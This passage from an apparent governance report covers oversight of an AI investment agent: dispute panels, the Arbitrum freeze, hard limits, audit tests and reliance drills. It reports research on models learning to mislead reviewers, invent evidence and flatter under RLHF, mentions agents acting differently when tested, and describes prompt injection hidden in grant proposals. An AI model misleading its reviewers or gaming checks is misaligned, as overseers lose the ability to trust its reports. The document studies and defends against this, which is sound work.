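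The Council has since lost even its advisory role. In November 2025 Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the fund's ethical guidelines, as European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports. Under the interim guidelines that the finance ministry issued that month, the Council still gathers information about companies by the same criteria and passes it to the bank, but it no longer recommends what to do, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*.

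The government wanted the fund to remain a broad global index fund, which owns shares in most large companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* suggests that the government feared it would be advised to exclude the largest technology companies, and argues that the decision protects companies that are big enough. In the government's defence, an elected parliament has a better claim than an appointed council to decide how to invest the nation's savings. The government asked a committee to propose a new framework by 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*.

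Either way, the Council lost its role just as its advice might have become very expensive to follow. The foundation's trustees could be tempted to take away their panel's role if it ordered a costly change. They should be able to change the panel's powers, but only with perhaps six months' notice and never in a case that is already open.

### A council that can act within hours

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on the Ethereum blockchain. A DAO governs it and elects the 12 members of its Security Council. If nine of them sign, they can change the network's core programs immediately, without a vote.

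In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, over a weekend. Late the following Monday, the council froze 30,766 ether that the thieves had left on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how the council did this without the thieves' key. The council replaced the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction as if it came from the thieves' address. It used that version to move the ether to an address from which only the DAO could release it, then restored the original program. The steps took effect together, so nobody else could use the altered program.

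Returning the money took far longer than freezing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that the DAO approved the release in a first vote with 90.96% in favour. Bankless calculated that the remaining steps, including a binding vote of at least two weeks and several compulsory waiting periods, would take another 35 days.

Freezing money quickly and releasing it slowly is sensible. If the council freezes the wrong account, the DAO can release the money, but nobody can reliably recover ether sent to the wrong person. The foundation's panel could likewise let one member block a purchase for ten days but require a full hearing before ordering a sale.

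The council does not always act quickly. In October 2025 it completed an urgent repair about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, notified it, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A repair in May 2026 took almost three days, according to another notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). No funds were at risk in either case, and the council may have used the extra time in May to check its work. The foundation could measure its own panel's speed with a practice call on a weekend.

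Freezing stolen money helps only if some of it is still within reach. In October 2026, thieves took an estimated $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ether, worth about $15 million at mid-November prices, and 74.6 million of the network's own ARB tokens. The issuer of a dollar-linked token can often block stolen tokens, but no company can freeze ether everywhere. An agent's ether payments therefore need stricter checks beforehand than its bank transfers.

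### Juries and token votes

Some blockchain systems let strangers with a financial stake in the answer decide disputes. These systems are cheap and quick, and the programs that hold the money can carry out the ruling automatically.

Kleros works like a paid jury. People deposit its token, PNK, to become eligible, and a program draws jurors at random, favouring those with larger deposits. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee and part of the minority's deposits. Either side can appeal by paying for a larger jury, which grows from three members to seven, then 15, then 31.

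Jurors cannot easily coordinate with strangers, so the safest vote is usually the answer that most people would find obvious. This should work well for questions like whether a designer delivered a logo on time. It is less suitable for the housing bonds, because a juror who thinks the trustees are right but expects most others to side with the firm has a reason to vote for the firm. The foundation would also have to show its records to anonymous jurors.

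A Kleros verdict can have legal force if the parties arrange for it beforehand. In a Mexican rental dispute, an arbitrator agreed to base his award on a Kleros jury's verdict, and a court enforced the award in 2021. A DAO could use a similar arrangement when the other side's assets are in a bank account, which a blockchain program cannot control.

UMA holds a vote only when someone challenges a proposed answer. The proposer puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, often two hours. If someone does, the dispute can go to a vote of people who have deposited UMA's token. They vote secretly and reveal their votes afterwards, and those who voted with the minority lose a small part of their deposited tokens.

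UMA's token holders settle Polymarket's disputed bets. In March 2025 Polymarket's users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the bet as "yes", although Ukraine and the United States did not sign a deal until 30 April. One holder reportedly cast about five million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

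This holder cast a quarter of the votes, which was not enough to decide the result alone. But voters discuss disputes openly before they vote, and anyone who expects a large holder to win can avoid a penalty by voting the same way. So a penalty meant to encourage honest votes can increase the influence of a few large holders.

A token vote is also risky when controlling it costs less than the money in dispute. Judging by the reported figures, voters used about 20 million tokens. At an assumed $1.50 each, an attacker could match all of them for $30 million, which is less than a DAO's $50 million fund. The attack would cost more than that, because the purchase would push up the token's price and a corrupt ruling would probably make it collapse. Even so, a DAO should not let such a vote release its whole fund.

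### Human juries for AI funding decisions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warns that if an AI decides which projects receive funding, applicants will fill their proposals with hidden instructions to give them all the money, according to ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?*. He proposes instead an open competition in which anyone could enter an AI model that suggests how to divide the money. People could challenge a model's suggestions, and a human jury would check a sample of them.

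Competition helps because a hidden instruction that works on one model may not work on another, and a rival has a reason to expose the mistake. The jury's work also stays manageable because it can check a sample of decisions. Suppose a DAO makes 1,000 grants and the jury checks 50 at random. If a hidden instruction has won money for 20 bad projects, the jury has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. That chance should be higher if outsiders can also send the jury suspicious grants.

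The jury has to check the grants before the money is sent, because afterward it can mostly only document losses. It also needs a rule that when it finds a bad grant, the DAO holds back all of the model's suggestions until someone has searched them for the same trick. Cancelling only that grant would leave the other 19 in place. The proposal suits grants much better than trades, because grants can usually wait a week.

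### When the people with a veto become the target

Anyone who can block the agent is a target for bribery, threats and hacking. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes the panel less likely to act in time. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given member's key in a year, and each member has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given day. If these events are independent, a panel of three faces the following risks.

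| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that too few members are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | under 0.001% | 27% |

Two signatures are best for a block that lasts until a case ends. One is enough for a block that expires after ten days, since a thief with one stolen key could do little harm with such a short block. The figures are too optimistic if all three members keep their keys the same way, because one trick might then work on all of them.

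The veto-holders can also abuse their power. In a reply to the Arbitrum council's April notice on the DAO's forum, Robby Greenfield supported the freeze but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any Ethereum address that interacts with the network. The same method would work on money that isn't stolen. Other members asked for published rules on when the council may act, who may request it and what it must report afterwards.

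Their concern is justified, but removing the power would have left $71 million with the thieves. A narrower power is often possible. The custodian can accept blocks from the foundation's panel, except on scholarships, and reject any payment order from it. A thief who stole the panel's keys could then delay some investments, but could not take money or stop a student's instalment.

People who control frozen assets also face legal claims. US authorities suspected North Korean hackers of the Kelp theft, and some American families hold unpaid court judgments against North Korea. The families' lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, posted a court's restraining notice in the forum thread where the DAO was discussing the release, arguing in effect that the money should go to his clients. The court later let the DAO vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, but the restraint still applied to the ether there, according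 to the Arbitrum Foundation.

Binance's request for its frozen tokens shows how the people who hold such powers now protect themselves. The exchange offered to cover the council members' legal costs, with no cap or end date, except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct (Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*). CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the binding vote had reached the required turnout, with 160.6 million tokens in favour, above the threshold of 150 million.

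The foundation's panel members face smaller claims, but a lawsuit over a $4 million holding could still ruin one of them. The foundation should insure them before their first case, with the same exception for fraud. Otherwise, a member who fears that the investment firm will sue may find a reason to rule in its favour.

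## Turning findings and rulings into changes in the agent

The panel's ruling against the housing bonds does not by itself change the agent. A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) and on the text it receives in each run, including the operator's instructions, and the ruling changes neither. The agent will go on ranking bonds by interest and credit rating until someone at the investment firm changes its instructions, data, limits or model.

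### Remedies, from the least to the most certain

| Remedy | Effect on the agent's behaviour | Who does it | How fast | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the transaction or pay compensation | None | Investment firm | Days, or months for illiquid assets | Custodian's record of the assets or money |
| Rewrite the instructions | Likely but unreliable | Firm's engineers | Hours, plus testing | New version number; test results |
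| Retrain or replace the model | Often larger, but hard to predict | Firm or model supplier | Weeks or months | New model version; full set of tests |
| Tighten a hard limit | Certain for anything the limit can measure | Bank, broker or gateway staff | A day or two | A test order that the gateway rejects |
| Remove a permission or tool | Certain if the agent has no other route | Bank, broker or firm | Minutes | A failed attempt with the old credentials |
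| Suspend the agent | Certain but temporary | Finance director | Immediately | No new orders at the bank or broker |
| Retire the agent | Certain and permanent | Trustees and firm | Weeks | Cancelled credentials; a final reconciliation |

The more certain remedies also tend to block more useful work. Suppose the foundation holds $10 million of corporate bonds that pay one percentage point more than government bonds. Barring the agent from holding corporate bonds would prevent another dispute like this one but would cost the foundation $100,000 a year. A limit on illiquid bonds would keep most of that income.

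A quick remedy often makes sense while the firm prepares a slower one. The finance director could immediately withdraw the agent's permission to buy corporate bonds and restore it once the firm has tested the narrower limit. The FSB's draft similarly treats many compensating controls as temporary until a firm fixes the underlying problem. In a 2026 article, the Debevoise & Plimpton lawyers Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues advise firms to establish corrective measures for agents that exceed their authority, from restricting their permissions to decommissioning them.

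The auditor should check a repair by trying the forbidden action and seeing whether it fails, because the agent's own word is not proof. If the auditor asks the agent whether it misread the mandate, the agent may say yes and promise to do better even if it read the mandate correctly. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences teaches models to treat a challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

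### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

Adding the panel's rule to the agent's instructions would probably help. But in tests in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), violations still got through in about 15% of cases when Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its instructions, and in 13% of cases from unfamiliar areas. A separate model trained to check proposed actions reduced both figures to about 8% and blocked fewer legitimate requests. The comparison is slightly uneven because the checking model judged fixed proposals, while the agent could revise its own.

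An instruction is less useful when the agent lacks the facts to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents an organisation's general rules but withheld the details that showed when a rule applied. The rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The foundation's agent similarly had no data on how often the housing bonds traded when it bought them. If it were told to avoid illiquid bonds but not given that data, it would have to guess which bonds were illiquid.

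The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested AI systems that plan responses to cyberattacks. Adding a written policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Enforcing the rules with ordinary code reduced the risk without making the plans cover less of the task.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a model's instructions a "Pretty Please" request. It recommends hard enforcement for any rule with a concrete definition and leaves vague rules, such as one against flattery, to less exact methods. This division seems right for the foundation, because a program can measure the share of illiquid assets but not prudence.

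Blocking an action doesn't have to make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks in ordinary code could raise the share of tasks that agents completed, because some forbidden actions would have spoiled the rest of the task. The checks must be impossible to bypass and quick enough for trading, which *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes as the key engineering challenge. Speed should be a minor problem for the foundation, whose agent makes one transaction every two and a half minutes.

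Retraining can build a rule into the model, but violations may remain. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) trained an agent to choose portfolios under a mandate with six rules, then tested it without outside enforcement. Agents that had not learned the mandate broke it on 96–98% of test days. Subtracting points for violations during training reduced this to 33.4%, and a method that steered the agent's choices more directly towards the rules reduced it to 4.8%. At that rate, the agent would still break the mandate on about 12 of the 252 trading days in a year, so a retrained agent still needs the external limit.

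### Translating one ruling

Suppose the panel's decision on the housing bonds includes a general rule that the agent may hold no more than 5% of the fund, or $2.5 million, in illiquid assets of any kind.

The firm first needs a definition of "illiquid" that a program can apply. It could count a holding as illiquid if the holding is larger than the amount other investors trade in five average days, based on the past 20 trading days. If other investors trade $10,000 of a housing bond a day, the foundation's $500,000 holding is ten times the $50,000 threshold, so all of it counts towards the 5%.

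The gateway then rejects any purchase that would take illiquid assets above $2.5 million. The fund already holds $4 million of housing bonds, so the gateway must allow sales while the fund is over the limit.

The gateway could also shrink an order to fit the limits. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) describes a program that takes a portfolio proposed by a language model and finds the closest one that meets every limit. Cutting a $300,000 purchase to $200,000 is fairly safe. Choosing a different bond for the other $100,000 is a new investment decision, and *BiasMix-Finance* does not consider returns or trading costs. The gateway should return that choice to the agent.

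The agent also needs an instruction, or it may keep proposing purchases that the gateway blocks and leave the money in cash. The instruction should give the panel's reason, which is that the fund may have to sell bonds quickly when share prices fall. It should tell the agent to check a daily liquidity report before buying a bond, and to ask the finance director about purchases that meet the definition but seem to defeat its purpose.

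The auditor writes the tests, starting with the original case and then changing it.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The original eight weeks of market data | The agent stops buying housing bonds before they pass 5% |
| Hospital bonds that rarely trade | The agent applies the same rule to them |
| A bond missing from the liquidity report | The agent treats it as illiquid |
| A dealer's email says a bond trades daily, but the report shows no trades | The agent relies on the report |
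| Small holdings in 80 bonds, each just inside the definition | The agent asks the finance director |
| Bonds already in the fund stop trading | The agent buys no more, but does not sell in a hurry |
| A government bond that trades heavily | The agent buys it as usual |

The gateway would miss the 80 small holdings, so that test shows whether the instruction adds any protection beyond the gateway. The last test checks that the agent has not become too cautious, because an agent that refused to buy any bonds would never break the panel's rule but would fail to invest the fund.

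Before release, a panel member should confirm that the definition and the tests match the ruling. Otherwise the firm could technically comply by defining "illiquid" so narrowly that no bond qualifies.

### Fifty-nine tests without a failure

The gateway needs only a few tests on either side of $2.5 million, but the agent needs many more. These tests are run on a test copy, and the auditor's sampling formula gives the number needed. If the agent fails 5% of the time, its chance of passing 59 independent tests in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if it passes all 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time on cases like the ones tested.

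The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the agent will handle in use. If the auditor takes one case and changes only the bond issuer's name 58 times, she may in effect have only one test. She must also recognise every failure and test an exact copy of the live agent, as in an audit.

The auditor must also set the number of tests before she starts. If the agent fails one of the 59, it would be misleading to run a few more until the results look better. To draw the same conclusion, she would need no more than one failure in 93 tests.

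The firm can also pass by chance if it submits enough versions of the agent. Suppose it submits ten versions, each of which fails 5% of the time, and the auditor gives each one 59 new tests. There is a 39% chance that at least one version passes them all. The auditor should therefore record every attempt, ask what the firm changed between attempts, and keep a second set of 59 tests that the firm never sees.

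A failure rate just below 5% is still high. If the agent considers 40 thinly traded bonds a month, it could make nearly two wrong decisions. The gateway would block most of them. But where the agent's judgement is the only protection, as with the 80 small holdings, the auditor should ask for the 299 clean tests that bring the limit down to 1%. Running the tests takes little time, though writing 299 different cases would take her much longer.

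### Training an agent on reviewers' approvals

The investment firm could also use the finance director's decisions as training data. If she answers 120 requests a month, after a year the firm has 1,440 examples of what she approves and refuses. The FSB's draft encourages firms to track when people override an AI system and use the patterns to improve it. Using her refusals this way is sensible if someone studies the reasons for them. Rewarding the agent for each approval is riskier, because it can win approval by making bad requests look better as well as by making better requests.

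Most chatbots go through a similar process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes models more accurate or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten student programmers to judge 250 outputs of each kind from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

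People approved more of the outputs after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In the setting where approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). People also became worse at spotting mistakes. They accepted 41% of one question-answering model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For incorrect programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

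The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One faulty program passed all four tests a reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers did not see the stories. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

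Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the two question-answering settings with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model. They accept that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead.

In their reply, published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that a person with limited time cannot check a long document for each answer. The second point fairly describes many reviewers, but the original paper should have explained how little of the text its models were given.

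The criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it does suggest that training on approvals is most dangerous when the reviewer cannot check the facts. If the finance director sees only the agent's explanation, her approval rewards a good explanation. Her approval is more likely to reward a good payment if she also sees the purchase order and the custodian's figures.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when the facts were available. They had models act as prosecutors in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them for making a juror more likely to convict. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

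Telling the models not to use misleading tactics helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Their reasoning sometimes showed that they could identify the forbidden tactics, but they used them anyway. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims hardly helped. Penalties for misleading tactics cut their use by more than half, but left the models less persuasive than they would have been otherwise. The models were small and the juror was another AI, so the size of the effect on a human reviewer is unknown.

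Training on approvals can also make an agent repeat a reviewer's opinions to her. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that this tendency grows when answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward. They propose a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop the growth. If the finance director has said she likes housing bonds, her approval of buying more of them is weak evidence that the purchase is good.

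### Rewarding verified results

A better approach is to reward what someone has verified. The firm could reward the agent for a payment only after someone matches the invoice to the supplier's records, and for a trade only if its price was close to the market price. Wen and colleagues did the equivalent, rewarding their models only for correct answers and programs. Correctness improved, and the models misled people much less often than those trained on predicted approval.

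Investment returns are a poor reward, although anyone can verify them. The housing bonds paid $48,000 a year more than the bonds they replaced, so an agent rewarded for income would learn to buy more of them. Some results also arrive too late. For example, a forged invoice may look genuine for months. For judgements such as whether a bond suits the mandate, the firm may have to use the opinions of reviewers, who should have had enough time and seen the evidence.

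The firm should also keep some checks out of training. Once it trains the agent to pass a check, a good result may show only that the agent has learned that check, much as Wen and colleagues' program passed the simple tests that people tend to write. The FSB's draft recommends ongoing tests on data not used in training. For the foundation, these would include the auditor's secret tests and her latest findings. If the firm later trains the agent on an old finding, she should write new cases to replace it.

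### When a supplier changes the model

A model supplier can undo a repair to an agent by updating the model, without knowing that the repair exists. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. An agent using the updated model might have become more likely to agree with its reviewers even though its operator had changed nothing. The *SOCpilot* results suggest that an instruction that works well with one model might increase violations with the next.

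The foundation's contract should require notice of changes, and the firm should request a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one. The FSB's draft describes banks that put notification clauses in their contracts and check suppliers' release notes for new features the banks have not approved. These steps do not help if the supplier does not mention a change.

The firm can look for unannounced changes by repeating the 59 tests every week, which would cost about $600 a year. The tests are almost certain to produce at least one failure if a change raises the failure rate to 10%, but have only about a 70% chance of doing so if it raises the rate to 2%.

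One failure does not prove that the supplier changed anything. An agent with a constant 1% failure rate would still fail at least once in about 45% of weeks. The firm should run the failed case another 50 times and compare the results with earlier runs. If the agent has clearly become worse, the finance director could lower the agent's approval threshold for trades to $5,000 until the firm returns to the old version or repairs the new one.

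### When rulings conflict

Two rulings can each be reasonable but impossible to follow together. Suppose an earlier ruling requires the foundation's $17.5 million of bonds to earn at least 4% a year, to help pay for scholarships, and a later one limits illiquid bonds to $2.5 million. If liquid bonds pay 3.5% and illiquid ones pay 5%, the average is only about 3.7% even with the full $2.5 million in illiquid bonds, so the agent must break one of the rulings.

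A program can find conflicting limits before the agent does, by checking whether any portfolio satisfies them all. The firm should run this check whenever the panel issues a ruling or market conditions change a lot. Only the panel should resolve a conflict, because otherwise the firm could choose whichever ruling it prefers.

The agent still needs to know what to do while it waits. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, ranks its rules, with the system's hard limits first, then the client's firm policies, then general guidance. The foundation could use a similar order and place the liquidity limit above the income target. If two rulings have the same rank, the agent should choose the action that is easier to undo, which usually means holding cash. Each new ruling should list the earlier ones it replaces.

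Giving the agent the full text of every past case can mislead it. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), agents worked through queues of ten items, such as refund requests. The seventh item was always one the agent should not approve. In some queues, the third item looked similar but was fine to approve. Correctly approving the third item could make an agent more likely to approve the seventh by mistake. The foundation should give its agent the current rule and the reason for it, and keep the case histories for the panel.

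### A public register of open findings

Changes are easy to forget once the hearing or audit is over, so the auditor should keep a register of every finding and ruling that requires one, and publish it on the foundation's website. The first entries might look like this.

| Required change | Source | Due | Status | Proof needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut housing bonds to 2% of the fund | Panel | Nine months | Open; now 5.1% | Custodian's holdings |
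| Limit illiquid assets to 5% | Panel | Two weeks | Awaiting auditor's test | Rejected test order; 59 clean tests |
| Stop duplicate invoice payments | Audit | One month | Closed | Refund; rejected test payment |
| Record the bonds the agent considered but did not buy | Audit | Next audit | Refused by the firm | Trustees' decision |

The firm can report that it has finished a repair, but only the auditor should be able to close the entry in the register. She should reopen it if the fault returns. The register should list refusals separately from unfinished work.

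Missing a deadline should have a consequence that takes effect without another hearing. For example, if the firm has not set up the illiquid-asset limit after two weeks, the custodian could block all purchases of corporate bonds until the firm does. The firm would have a reason to finish quickly, and the fund would be safer in the meantime.

A public register also helps the investment firm's other clients, whose agents may have the same fault. The FSB's draft encourages financial institutions to share incidents and near-misses through secure channels, which would suit details too sensitive to publish. If the gateway has stopped checking the list of approved accounts, thieves could use a public description of the fault to target the firm with fake invoices. Until the firm has repaired the gateway, the public entry should give only the grade of the finding and the date the repair is due.

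## Testing whether reviewers catch faults

The public register lists only the faults that someone noticed. If the finance director approves a forged invoice and the auditor's sample misses it, the invoice doesn't appear in the register, and the trustees may take the short list as good news. The foundation therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its agent.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can fail for reasons other than carelessness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person who oversees an AI system to reduce its risks is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

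- **Causal power:** she can change the outcome.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to see the risk and what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide freely and carry out her decision.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

These conditions come from philosophy, psychology and law, not from an experiment. Each is a matter of degree, so the foundation still has to decide how much is enough.

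| Condition | Finance director | Auditor | Panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can refuse a request or stop the agent | Can report a fault but cannot stop a payment | Can block purchases through the custodian |
| Epistemic access | Sees the custodian's figures, but not how often a bond trades | Sees full records, but not the model's internals | Depends on the evidence both sides supply |
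| Self-control | Handles 120 requests a month between other tasks | Reads 200 records a quarter, many of them alike | Has few cases and several weeks for each |
| Fitting intentions | Also has to get scholarships paid on time | May hope to work for the investment firm later | May fear a lawsuit from the firm |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the reviewer influence. If the agent can later resubmit a refused payment under a new number, the finance director's power to refuse it is close to a pseudo-option. The trustees can check this by having her refuse a test request and confirming with the bank that no order for that payment arrives that week.

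The finance director's intentions are harder to check. Suppose a request to change a student's bank details arrives the day before an instalment is due. If she refuses it, the payment will be late and she will have to handle the complaint. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. Their example is a human resources manager who has to guard against unfair hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interviews. The foundation could send such requests to her deputy, who is not responsible for the scholarship schedule.

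### How easily people follow an AI

Automation bias varies greatly with who is reviewing and what they have to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The foundation's approval screen should therefore make refusing a request as easy as approving it. Requiring a written report to refuse but only one click to approve would encourage reviewers to approve.

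Many volunteers in such experiments have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The finance director might do better than an online worker, though 13 studies on different tasks are too few to say by how much.

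There is still little evidence from financial decisions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, randomly assigned to be either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their original choice.

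About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Most people (81%) revised their choice, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice, going about halfway on average. Adding a short explanation to the advice made no detectable difference.

So the AI had a large influence, but people did not simply copy it, perhaps partly because they had already chosen a portfolio themselves. Choi and colleagues did not test this, because no participant saw the advice before choosing. Sterz and colleagues suggest, based on other research, that reviewers may judge better if they form their own view before seeing the AI's. For a large trade, the finance director could look at the custodian's figures and write down roughly what she expects the agent to propose before she opens its request.

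The pension experiment cannot show how well people detect errors, because neither portfolio was a planted mistake. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Its participants made better decisions with an AI adviser that tailored its advice to them than with one that did not, but they could not tell which adviser was better. Paying more attention would not have helped them much, because they did not know what good advice looked like.

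Reviewers also miss faults when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Los Angeles court that rules on unpaid debts when the debtor does not respond. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Of 188 sampled cases that the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller one, and 32% had errors that the court should have made the creditor correct first. The researchers' own assistants took 14 minutes per case.

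Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passage in the case file that supports it. In a test with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and that giving people evidence they can check reduces this risk. This is another reason to show the finance director the purchase order as well as the agent's explanation.

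None of these experiments involved someone approving an agent's payments day after day. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The foundation's own measurements are therefore more useful to it than any published percentage.

### Approval fatigue

The best figures on repeated approvals come from software development. In Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, an agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading.

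A high approval rate cannot prove that reviewers catch faults, though they may well do so. Suppose the finance director reviews 120 requests a month and 1% of them are faulty. If she caught every fault and refused nothing else, she would approve 99% of the requests. Someone who approved every request without reading it would approve 100%, a difference of about one request a month. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, the trustees need to know how many of the approved requests were faulty.

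The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

Users who approve fewer steps are not always paying less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users in an earlier Anthropic study let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise an agent working on software, which the user can repair afterwards, but it suits payments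 badly because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

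These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic published them to support making the classifier the default in its product, and it did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same test. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that the foundation should not assume its own reviewer catches most faults.

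The finance director sees about six requests a day, far fewer than a busy programmer. She is more likely to tire if she saves them up for Friday afternoon. The foundation could limit her to ten requests at a sitting, which would cost nothing.

### Planting faults and keeping them away from real money

The foundation can make its own measurements by seeding faults. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, develop this idea into a "reliance drill", in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and watches whether people reject them. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The law firm Macfarlanes recommends such drills for AI agents in *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight*.

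Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance narrowly, as following an AI's advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To measure this at the foundation, the deputy could review the same requests as the finance director, but without the agent's explanations. If neither can spot a forged invoice from the documents on the screen, the director needs better documents rather than a warning to pay attention.

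As with her tests of the agent, the auditor should write the faults herself and keep them secret from the investment firm. Past findings and near-misses are the best source. She could include a duplicate invoice with a slightly different number, a payment to a student who has left university, and a regular supplier's invoice with new bank details. Some faults should be easy to spot and others difficult, because catching an obvious one, such as a $90,000 invoice for pencils, would show only that the finance director was paying minimal attention.

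The auditor should not ask the agent to produce the faults, because agents may behave differently when they detect a test.

A seeded request has to look like any other. It should arrive at a normal time, carry a number from the usual sequence and come with an explanation like the ones the agent writes. The finance director should know that the foundation runs drills, but not when. One trustee should also know the dates, so that the auditor is not the only person who can tell a drill from a real fraud.

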